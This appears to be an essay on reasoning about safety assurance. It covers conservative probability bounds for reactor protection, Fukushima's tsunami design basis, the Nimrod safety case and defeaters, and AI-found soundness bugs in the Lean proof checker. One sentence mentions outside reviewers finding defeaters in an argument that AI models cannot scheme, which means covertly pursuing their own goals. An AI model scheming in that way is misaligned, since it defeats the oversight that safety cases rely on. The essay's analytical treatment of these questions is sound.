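Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Their method suits a pair of protection systems like Sizewell B's, in which the second system is so simple that it may have no design faults. They call such a system "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail in a way that matters for safety.

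Let A be the complex primary system and B the simple backup. Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the chance that B is imperfect. A dangerous failure requires both systems to fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The last step requires A's failure on this demand to be independent of B's imperfection, once p_A and p_B are known. This is weaker than requiring independent failures, which would mean that B fails no more often than usual on demands where A fails. The weaker condition allows an imperfect B to fail on all of those demands, and the calculation assumes that it does. Any fault in B exists before the demand arrives and is present for every demand, so a difficult demand does not make a fault more likely to exist. If p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻², the probability that both systems fail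 on the same demand is at most 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood a requirement, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Several proof checkers could likewise all accept a proof of the wrong specification. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C that a shared problem defeats both systems. With P_A and P_B for the assessor's estimates, the bound becomes approximately:

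P(both fail) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

With C at 10⁻⁵ and the same figures for the two systems, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both estimates to 10⁻⁴ would cut their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. Because the total can't fall below C, no improvement to either system could reach Sizewell B's 10⁻⁷. Littlewood and Rushby think a C of 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for genuine shared faults, but they choose 10⁻⁵ to cover any remaining link between the assessor's beliefs. British nuclear guidance also recommended claiming no better than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults.

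An Airbus A340 had a failure of this kind over Europe in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers to control the fuel pumps and used whichever seemed healthier, but the one it chose could not transmit its commands. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. The pumping and the warning both failed because the aircraft treated a computer that could not transmit commands as healthy. The crew made an emergency landing in Amsterdam.

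Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* offers an alternative that avoids assuming independent beliefs. An assessor may be 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is too. The chance that either claim is wrong is at most 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the two systems fail together less than once in 100 million demands. But without further evidence, the rule x + y − xy would turn the remaining 15% doubt into a worst-case failure probability of about 15%.

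The product also applies only to demands that both systems can handle. Sizewell B's secondary system was not designed for the rarest faults, so the primary system has no such backup for them. Adding a second system also makes unnecessary shutdowns more likely, because either system can trigger one. Even so, ONR describes a hard-wired protection system as up-to-date good practice in its assessment of Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor.

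### Who can supply the numbers

Each of these results depends on a number that someone has to judge. Bishop and colleagues found no clear record of how confident Sizewell B's assessors had been in the 10⁻³ figure, or how confident the regulator had needed them to be. Experts find it hard to give even one pair of values for x and y, and are particularly poor at judging very small probabilities. Yet if y is 10⁻⁴, lowering confidence from 99.91% to 99% makes the worst case about ten times higher.

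An expert may find it easier to judge whether a system is perfect. Bishop and colleagues imagine one who reasons that a design is very simple and has passed formal verification, so its makers may have got it completely right. This seems more natural than claiming that a complex program certainly has faults but will almost certainly not fail. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing them. Testing raises confidence in perfection slowly. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert starts with 50% confidence that a system is faultless, and 1,000 demands without a failure raise this to only about 62%.

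The 1998 study group wanted official guidance to recognise the importance of confidence and clarify what counts as adequate. British law already required operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and during the group's discussions someone proposed that operators should also be "as confident as reasonably practicable". Regulators had not adopted the idea by 2011.

Records of past claims would give experts a starting point. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) says that expensive analyses supporting claims of very rare accidents are "so often wrong", even without bad faith. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima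 nuclear plant as examples. If one in 20 comparable claims had proved wrong, an expert who wanted to set x at 0.1% for the next one would have to explain why it was 50 times less likely to be wrong.

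## Fukushima Daiichi and a flood larger than the plant was designed for

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) operated Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station with six reactors on the north-east coast of Japan. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami more than twice as high as TEPCO had planned for flooded the site, and three reactors melted down. Experts had argued about whether the protection software at Sizewell B would work when the reactor needed it. Fukushima's protection systems did work when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck, but most of them failed together about 50 minutes later, when the tsunami arrived.

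### The wave in the plans

A design basis is the set of events and conditions that a plant must withstand without losing any essential safety function. For a plant by the sea, it includes a maximum tsunami height. Engineers show that the plant stays safe up to that height, but this guarantee is conditional and does not cover a wave even one metre higher.

TEPCO obtained its permits for Fukushima Daiichi between 1966 and 1972, when Japan had no guideline on tsunamis. It designed the plant for the highest wave on record nearby, 3.1 metres, from the 1960 earthquake in Chile. Historical records were the usual basis at the time, according to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. But engineers commonly assumed an earthquake stronger and closer than any on record, because records that cover a short period may miss the worst case. The earthquake assessment for the first two reactors left out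 this margin. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014) adds that in 1967 TEPCO cut 25 metres off the 35-metre bluff where the plant would stand, to reduce construction costs and make it easier to move equipment.

The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) lists the later estimates, in metres above a local reference level.

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Tsunami height (m) |
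|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | Tsunami from Chile in 1960 | 3.1 |
| 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 |
| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7–5.0 |
| 2008 | Possible magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 |
| 2008 | Model of a great tsunami in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | about 13 |

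Water can climb higher on land than at the shore. The 2008 calculation for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake put the water at up to 15.7 metres on the site, where the ground around Units 1 to 4 was at 10 metres. In 2011 the water reached about 15.5 metres.

TEPCO raised its seawater pumps in response to the smaller revisions but took no precautions after the 2008 calculations. Its staff later gave the National Research Council three reasons: there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, neither the civil engineers' society nor government agencies assumed a large tsunami source there, and the origin of the tsunami of 869 needed more research. The second reason is weak, because a government earthquake research body had concluded in 2002 that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along that ocean trench. TEPCO asked the society to review the question, which would take about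 three years.

TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* calls the 2008 calculations hypothetical and points out that the real earthquake matched neither model because it involved a much broader area. One calculation had therefore predicted a flood close to the real one despite assuming a different earthquake. But the plant's safety depended on the water's height, which was well above 6.1 metres in both models.

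TEPCO could have made a rough estimate of δ, the chance that its assumption would fail. Researchers suggested in 2001 that very large tsunamis might strike Japan's east coast every 800 to 1,100 years. At that rate, the chance of one during 40 years of operation is about 4 to 5%. This estimate is for the coast rather than the site, and more research could have improved it, but research alone would not have made the plant safer in the meantime. The National Research Council found TEPCO's lack of urgency puzzling and listed precautions less disruptive than a new harbour wall, such as sealing entrances, raising the batteries or putting spare equipment on higher ground. These might not have kept out the 2011 flood, but they could have given the operators more time.

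### Why the assumption went unchallenged

Before 2011, Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although stronger ones had struck Chile and Alaska in the 1960s. The IAEA attributes the failure to prepare to a deeper belief, reinforced over decades, that the technical design of Japan's plants was robust enough. In some cases officials did not update regulations or hold complex emergency drills because the public might have concluded that the plants were unsafe. TEPCO's probabilistic studies left out flooding, even though water from a leaking pipe had entered Unit 1's emergency power room in 1991.

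Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed its own commission, which was harsher. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) calls the accident "manmade" and blames collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulator had told operators that they did not need to consider a station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current (AC) power, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. It then asked the operators to write the justification for leaving blackouts out.

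The commission also found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. According to The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012), a paper from a 2006 study session stated that a 14-metre tsunami could disable the plant's power equipment.

TEPCO's accident plans did not allow for severe accidents at several reactors at once or for damage to the surrounding region that would delay help. The IAEA describes these omissions as typical of international practice at the time, so Japanese institutions are only part of the explanation.

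### How one flood disabled several layers

Nuclear plants rely on defence in depth, which means layers of protection that are each meant to work if the one before fails. Most of the layers at Fukushima needed electricity. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay, and cooling systems have to remove that heat. The earthquake cut every outside power line, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed.

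The seawalls, built for 5.5 metres, stopped the first wave, but the second overwhelmed them. It wrecked the shoreline pumps that supplied cooling water to ten of the thirteen generators. The other three were air-cooled, an example of diversity. But water also entered the buildings through doors, air intakes and cable openings. In one basement it ruined the switchgear, the equipment that routes electricity, for two of the air-cooled generators. Both generators appeared undamaged but could not deliver power. Only the air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept running.

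The plant's batteries should have let each reactor cope for eight hours without AC power. At Units 1, 2 and 4, the flood disabled the batteries or their connections within about 15 minutes. The operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer see the pressure or water level in their reactors, and they had no procedures for this situation.

At Unit 1, operators had paused the cooling system just before the tsunami arrived, a normal step to stop the reactor from cooling too quickly, and they could not restart it. They prepared to inject water with firefighting pumps, but these worked only below about 8 times atmospheric pressure, and the reactor was near 70. The valves that would have released the pressure needed electricity and compressed air. Fuel damage began four to five hours after the tsunami. Steam-driven pumps cooled Units 2 and 3 for longer, but the fuel in both reactors also melted after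 the pumps stopped.

The IAEA describes five levels of defence in depth. The earthquake and flood affected all of them.

| Level | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent departures from normal operation | The earthquake cut outside power |
| 2 | Detect and correct departures | The flood disabled instruments and controls |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers foresaw | The flood disabled generators, switchgear and pumps |
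| 4 | Limit severe accidents and protect the containment | Operators lacked power for valves and instruments |
| 5 | Reduce harm from radiation that escapes | Earthquake damage hampered the emergency centre, and radiation later forced staff to leave it |

These levels were much less independent than they appeared, like the two layers with a shared power supply in the earlier calculation. More generators of the same kind would have helped little if TEPCO had put them in the same basements.

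The National Diet of Japan's commission doubted that the tsunami was the only cause. It thought the earthquake might have opened a small leak in Unit 1's cooling system, and that one emergency power supply might have failed before the water reached it. Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority later concluded that the flood had disabled that power supply. The IAEA found no indication that the earthquake's shaking had damaged the main safety features.

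### Two plants that survived

The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, at 80 kilometres rather than 150, and also faced a 13-metre tsunami. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had started from much the same historical record as TEPCO. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Tohoku Electric estimated from surveys that past tsunamis averaged about 3 metres in height, but built the plant at a height of 14.7 metres.

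The main site stayed dry, and one of its five outside power lines survived. Some water reached a basement and disabled two generators, but all three reactors were safely cold within half a day. A visiting team from the IAEA (2012) found the plant "remarkably undamaged". But the site may have ended up less than a metre above the wave, because the earthquake lowered the nearby coast by more than a metre.

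Surviving power supplies helped as well as height. At Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres south of Daiichi and also run by TEPCO, a 9-metre tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators and the seawater pumps. But one outside power line and the batteries still worked, so the operators could monitor and control the reactors. Workers replaced damaged parts and laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable, and all four reactors were in cold shutdown by 15 March. The National Research Council believes the outcome could have been far worse if that power line had failed.

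### Looking for the cliff edge

After the accident, regulators asked more often what would happen if an event exceeded a plant's design basis. The European Union's stress tests of 2011 and 2012 required nuclear plant operators to consider such earthquakes and floods, then to assume that their plants' defences failed one after another, however unlikely that seemed. Operators also had to look for cliff edges, points at which a slightly worse event causes a sudden loss of safety.

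Fukushima Daiichi had such a point at about 10 metres. A flood a little above 6 metres would probably have disabled the shoreline pumps and, with them, most of the generators, but the air-cooled generators, switchgear and batteries would still have been available. Above 10 metres, water could enter the buildings around Units 1 to 4 and run down to the electrical equipment in the basements. A few more centimetres of water could therefore have raised h, the risk once the assumption has failed, from moderate to very high. An engineer could have found this point from the plant's drawings without knowing how likely such a flood was.

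Japan's new rules, in force since 2013, require protection against the simultaneous loss of all safety functions through a common cause, as well as measures for severe accidents. Plant owners must also regularly reassess their safety margins. According to the IAEA, by 2014 countries in the Convention on Nuclear Safety were reporting extra equipment for long losses of power and cooling. In 2015 they adopted the Vienna Declaration, which says that new plants should be designed to avoid radioactive releases large enough to require long-term protective measures, even if an accident happens.

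### Measures that work whatever the cause

Someone can always imagine a larger flood than the one engineers plan for. The 2011 tsunami reached almost 40 metres at one place farther north. No company can build for every conceivable event, so it has to choose a limit, and any limit will look foolish after a disaster that exceeds it.

This objection is reasonable when applied to building ever higher seawalls, but weaker against measures that work whatever the cause. Nobody can list everything that might cut off a reactor's electricity, just as nobody can be sure that an AI threat model is complete. But a reactor has only three fundamental safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat and confining radioactive material. Engineers can assume that all power is lost, without specifying why, and work out how to keep the fuel cool. A portable pump that keeps the fuel cool lowers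 h for floods, fires and causes nobody has thought of.

The United States had already taken this approach after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it required plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to explosions or fire. The National Diet of Japan's commission thought the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if Japan's regulator had passed these measures on to TEPCO and TEPCO had adopted them. After an earthquake damaged another of its plants in 2007, TEPCO installed a connection for fire engines and a protected emergency building at Fukushima Daiichi, and both helped its staff respond to the accident in 2011.

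Portable equipment only helps, however, if it arrives in time and can be connected. The first power truck reached the site at about 22:00, after the fuel in Unit 1 had begun to be damaged. By the next morning there were 23 power vehicles, but TEPCO found almost no working switchgear to connect them to. Workers restored some power to Unit 1 at 15:30 that day, and within minutes a hydrogen explosion damaged the connection.

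In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare for the loss of all AC power at every reactor on a site. They must rely first on installed equipment, then on protected portable equipment kept nearby, and finally on supplies from elsewhere.

Engineers still have to decide how long such measures must last. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi had allowed for eight hours without AC power, but Units 1 and 2 went without it for nine days and Units 3 and 4 for more than fourteen. The American order requires plants to be able to keep the fuel cool indefinitely, which assumes that outside supplies can reach the site.

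## The Nimrod aircraft and a safety case that presumed safety

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. As at Fukushima, someone had written down the danger beforehand, in this case as Hazard H73 in the Nimrod's safety case, which had taken nearly four years to produce. But the people who wrote and checked the safety case already believed the aircraft was safe, and none of them assessed H73 properly.

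### A hot duct beside the fuel pipes

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, describes the aircraft's last minutes in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). The crew had just refuelled in mid-air when they received a fire warning and a smoke warning almost together. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first warning another aircraft's crew saw the Nimrod explode. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that nobody on board could reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

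This was a dry bay, a compartment next to a fuel tank but not meant to contain fuel itself. A duct through the bottom of the bay carried air at about 400 degrees from one engine to restart another. JPT's *Risk management* explains that leaking fuel could pool there, and that the cramped fuel pipes nearby had many couplings that could leak.

Haddon-Cave's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traces the danger to three design changes: a duct fitted in about 1969, an extension to it in about 1979, and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. These dates come from the report's summary, as reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The Review concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the duct, and that a leaking coupling is the next most likely source of the fuel.

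### Hazards left open

From September 2002, British regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

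When BAE Systems handed over its part of the safety case in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was both. According to the Review's summary, the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state. The project team failed to read the reports carefully and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

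In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, part of the duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have alerted everyone involved. Army Technology reports that the project team's leader later said the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable" and should have graded it higher. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepts full responsibility for failings in how it applied its procedures, and apologises for them.

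### How the belief shaped the evidence

The Review blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Someone who believes this will tend to treat an open hazard as unfinished paperwork and look for a reason to close it. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave adds that the aircrew and engineers at the Nimrods' base had no part in the safety case, and that few of them knew it existed. The fleet's fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had caused no alarm, so people took the 30-year record as evidence of safety even though it included evidence of danger.

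The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. As a rough guide, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for software gives only an even chance of another 30 years without a fire of this kind after 30 years without one, with no other knowledge. Conditions had also changed. By 2004 the Nimrods had carried permanent refuelling equipment for only about 15 years, and the RAF was flying them harder as they aged, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

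BAE Systems, the project team and QinetiQ all believed that the aircraft was safe, and two of them relied on the work of the third without reading it properly, so what looked like three separate checks suffered a common-cause failure.

*The Nimrod Review* blames structure, culture and procedure during years of cuts and reorganisation, though Haddon-Cave did not think the Ministry of Defence was indifferent to safety. The Review also cites a 1998 report that had warned of low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod force.

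### Three kinds of defeater

Safety-case engineers have responded by making doubts a formal part of the argument. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, divide these doubts, which they call defeaters, into three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim may be false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the claim may not follow even if the evidence is correct.

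Their example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The argument is rebutted if Tweety is a penguin, undermined if Tweety is a bat, and undercut if Tweety is a chick too young to fly. The same division appears in research on the logic of argument, including Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*.

Suppose an engineer working on the Nimrod in 2004 had wanted to argue that fuel would not catch fire in the dry bay, based on service records that showed no such fire in 30 years. The engineer might have listed four defeaters.

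| Kind | Target | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Fuel from a leaking coupling can reach the hot duct |
| Rebutting | The claim | Fuel that overflows during refuelling can reach the hot duct |
| Undermining | The evidence | The records may leave out small fires |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The aircraft are now older and fly harder than in most of the years on record |

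### Counting the doubts that remain

Goodenough and colleagues call their approach eliminative induction, and it later became known as eliminative argumentation. It goes back to the philosopher Francis Bacon. Confidence in a claim grows only as people eliminate reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. If they have identified n defeaters and eliminated i of them, their confidence is i|n, which is read as "i out of n" and is neither a fraction nor a probability.

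The Nimrod engineer starts with a confidence of 0|4, with none of the four defeaters eliminated. Suppose the engineer compares the service records with the maintenance logs and finds no fires missing from the records. This eliminates the undermining defeater, so confidence rises to 1|4. More service records cannot eliminate the two rebutting defeaters, because fuel that has leaked without igniting could still ignite next time. The undercutting defeater also remains, since the aircraft really are older.

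The engineer could have split the doubts more finely and counted ten instead of four, so the total matters little. Goodenough and colleagues are mainly interested in the defeaters that remain, because someone has to decide whether to put more effort into removing them. They also hold that a successful test means nothing until someone works out which doubt it removes. By this standard, 30 years of flying added very little to the case for the dry bay.

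In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) lists ways engineers can respond when evidence contradicts a claim. They can fix the system, restrict the claim, show that the contrary evidence is mistaken, or accept lower confidence.

### Resolving a defeater in Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) introduced a stricter method that combines near-logical arguments with a systematic search for defeaters. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to record and resolve a defeater with the method's software. The Nimrod engineer could use it as follows.

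The engineer begins by attaching a doubt to the claim about the dry bay. The doubt can be as vague as a feeling that something is missing. The software then treats the claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, including the top claim, that the aircraft is safe. The safety case cannot be complete until the doubt is resolved.

Next, the engineer restates the doubt as a specific defeater, that fuel from a leaking coupling can reach the hot duct. A defeater has its own small argument, with evidence for or against it. Drawings show the duct in the bottom of the bay, where fuel pools, and the fleet has a history of leaks. This evidence confirms the defeater, so the engineers have to change the argument and probably the aircraft.

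Suppose they install a valve that keeps hot air out of the duct in flight, and accept that crews can no longer use the duct to restart an engine. They narrow the claim to flights on which the valve is closed. They mark the defeater as addressed but keep it in the safety case, with a note on the change, so that anyone who later considers reopening the duct knows why it was shut.

A reviewer may then raise another defeater, that the closed valve could let through enough hot air to ignite fuel. The engineers measure the duct's temperature with the valve closed and find it far too low to ignite fuel. This refutes the defeater, but the engineers also keep it on file in case someone has the same worry later.

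The valve might still jam open. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) advise in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that developers estimate the likelihood and consequences of residual doubts like this one, then make and record a conscious decision about them. If the valve jams open on one flight in 10,000 and fuel reaches the bay on one in 1,000, both happen on one in 10 million, provided they are independent. If poor maintenance can cause both, the true rate is higher. The engineers might accept this risk or fit a second valve.

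The safety case is finished when its developers have resolved every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The standard is "indefeasible" justification, which Bloomfield and Rushby define as confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. They also want evaluators to write a statement of their understanding of the system, their assessment of the safety case and their decision.

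These rules might have helped with the Nimrod, where engineers had recorded the fatal hazard, H73, but nothing prevented them from finishing the safety case without resolving it. However, the project team could still have accepted H73 as a residual risk, much as it classed the hazard as "Tolerable". The team would have had to write down a justification, but this helps only if someone competent reads it.

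One weakness of the software is that it assumes each step of an argument is sound unless someone attaches a defeater, and at the lowest level it checks only that evidence is present, not that it is good. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to a box for reviewers to tick because a defeater records the reason for an objection. But a reviewer who doesn't read the safety case will attach no defeaters, and the case will look as sound as one that has passed a thorough review.

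### A card for each defeater

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form that would make such neglect easier to see. They reviewed 46 papers, mostly on safety cases, and drew up 16 criteria for documenting defeaters. The resulting card records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who assessed it, when and where it arises, how engineers have dealt with it, and whether it is open, mitigated or residual.

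The safety argument for a drone that must detect and avoid other aircraft assumed that combining radar, a camera and radio position signals would make detection more reliable. But when the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify shared errors, and the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. According to the card, this problem occurred in 15 of 100 test missions.

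The card's remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. The card lists the remedy's limits: some drones cannot use it, and the drone may still miss another aircraft. The remedy also does nothing about radar clutter, which the card lists as a cause. A reader can spot this gap because the causes and the remedy are on one page.

A card for H73 would have required a reason for its severity rating, the professional background of whoever chose the rating, and an account of the remaining risk. Gohar and colleagues found that filling in cards also exposes empty defeaters, because several in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They have published 12 more cards but have not yet tested how other engineers use them.

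They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer leaves out serious defeaters or pads the list with trivial ones to make a safety case look robust. They suggest precautions such as having outsiders assess the case and using software to extract defeaters from logs and records of past failures.

### Confirmation bias and the case for safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for and find evidence that it is. She thinks safety analysts contribute most when they try to show that a system is unsafe.

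Haddon-Cave makes a similar criticism, calling many military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies". He is also wary of the diagrams engineers use to lay out their arguments, because the diagrams start from the goal of proving the system safe and their complexity can give false comfort. He wanted the armed forces to write shorter "Risk Cases" themselves, with front-line staff playing a major role. These would argue that the risks are under control rather than that the system is safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

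Eliminative argumentation is another answer. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking the engineer who writes a safety case to argue that the system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps them find faults. This is one company's experience, not a controlled comparison. The method also depends on the engineer wanting to find faults, which is less likely if an unresolved defeater would delay the product.

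Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, and he proposed changing them rather than abolishing them. Feakins and colleagues likewise attribute "paper safety", the production of documents that merely confirm a decision, to badly done safety cases. They want the argument to develop from risk management. They give the same reply to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases would harm AI developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They say that collecting evidence about risk is the main task in a good safety case.

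This defence is reasonable, but it lets supporters blame any failure on poor use, which makes the method hard to fault. The Nimrod at least shows that requiring a safety case by law does not ensure a good one.

### Numerical confidence

Some researchers have proposed techniques for calculating how much confidence a whole safety case deserves. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these techniques in 2017 and showed that they can produce implausible results. Supporters had usually tested a technique on an example where the answer looked sensible, which is itself a form of confirmation bias.

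Suppose, for example, that a method averages an assessor's confidence over 50 hazards. If the assessor is 99% confident that engineers have controlled 49 of them but has no confidence that they have controlled the hot duct, the average is still 97%, even though the duct alone could set the aircraft on fire.

Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this by calculating probabilities only for arguments that have passed their logical test. An open defeater on the duct would stop the argument from passing, so there would be no score to misread. They do not think a single number can express confidence in a safety case, and they use probabilities mainly for less critical systems and for residual doubts.

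*Certus* (2025) still quantifies confidence but adds a safeguard. It lets engineers describe confidence with fuzzy sets, which represent vague judgements such as "high", and write their own formulas for combining them. Before it calculates anything, the software checks those formulas against 12 rules for how defeaters should affect confidence. This can catch a formula that handles defeaters badly, but it can't detect that an assessor entered "high" without reading the evidence. The conservative methods developed for reactor software have the same limitation.

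### Defeaters that nobody has thought of

A list of defeaters can contain only the doubts someone has thought of. Engineers can add a general doubt, that they have overlooked a hazard, as Goodenough and colleagues do in their example of a medical keypad. But no finite search can eliminate that doubt completely. Goodenough and colleagues accept that further doubts are always possible, and that in practice people stop when they find no more that seem credible. They think eliminative argumentation makes the decision to stop visible so that others can challenge it.

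Searching more thoroughly for defeaters helps. Bloomfield and colleagues compare this search to hazard analysis, the established practice of systematically looking for ways a system could cause harm. Outside reviewers can also help, and have found defeaters in Google DeepMind's argument that its models cannot scheme, meaning covertly pursue their own goals. Some researchers use language models to suggest defeaters, though Gohar and colleagues caution that biases from training can limit what the models find.

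The search also has to continue after a system enters service. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends a process for investigating defeaters found after deployment, starting with the most significant. The rupture on the other Nimrod in 2004 would have been an obvious one to investigate.

Overlooked defeaters contribute to δ, the chance that a background assumption fails, and a safety case with no open defeaters does not estimate how much. But an automatic extinguisher in the Nimrod's dry bay could have helped whatever caused the fire, just as a portable pump can help at a reactor whatever caused the emergency. The Nimrod safety case did not address the lack of an extinguisher.

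## The Lean proof checker and the false proofs of 2026

QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod's safety case without having read the reports behind it. Proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof, guard against this kind of neglect. They also let people rely on proofs that nobody could read. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres, took about 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

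Readers of a proof that long have to assume the checker is sound. In 2026, people using AI repeatedly found ways to make proof checkers accept false statements.

### How a kernel limits what people must trust

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its users write proofs with tactics, which are programs that fill in routine steps, and increasingly with AI. Lean converts the result into a proof term, a complete record of the inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks it. A faulty tactic may produce a bad proof term, but the kernel should reject it. The kernel is therefore the core of Lean's trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a verified result to hold in practice. Because the proof term is complete, other people can write their own kernels and check it again.

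A single error in the kernel can make every statement provable. Suppose someone has proved both that 7 is even and that 7 is not even. Since 7 is even, the statement "either 7 is even or the Collatz conjecture is false" is true. But 7 is not even, so the Collatz conjecture must be false. The same steps would prove any other statement, including that the conjecture is true. Logicians write False for a statement that is never true, and a contradiction is a proof of False. People who look for soundness bugs therefore try to get the kernel to accept a proof of False.

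### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In March 2026 a search using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. On 22 July Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug mattered only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

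Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language.

The disproof was invalid. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that it exploited two unrelated bugs. The first was in how Lean's kernel handled inductive types, which are kinds of data defined by how they can be built. A family tree, for example, might consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees. This definition is nested because trees appear inside a list, and the kernel handles nested definitions by constructing a simpler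 auxiliary definition. If the original had a parameter that its contents never used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary definition and the kernel never checked it. A proof could put a meaningless expression in that parameter and use it to derive False.

The nanoda kernel did check that spot. But the version that accepted the disproof was a week old and had a different bug, in how it checked expressions that extract one component from a structure. The hidden expression was of this kind. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it, a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

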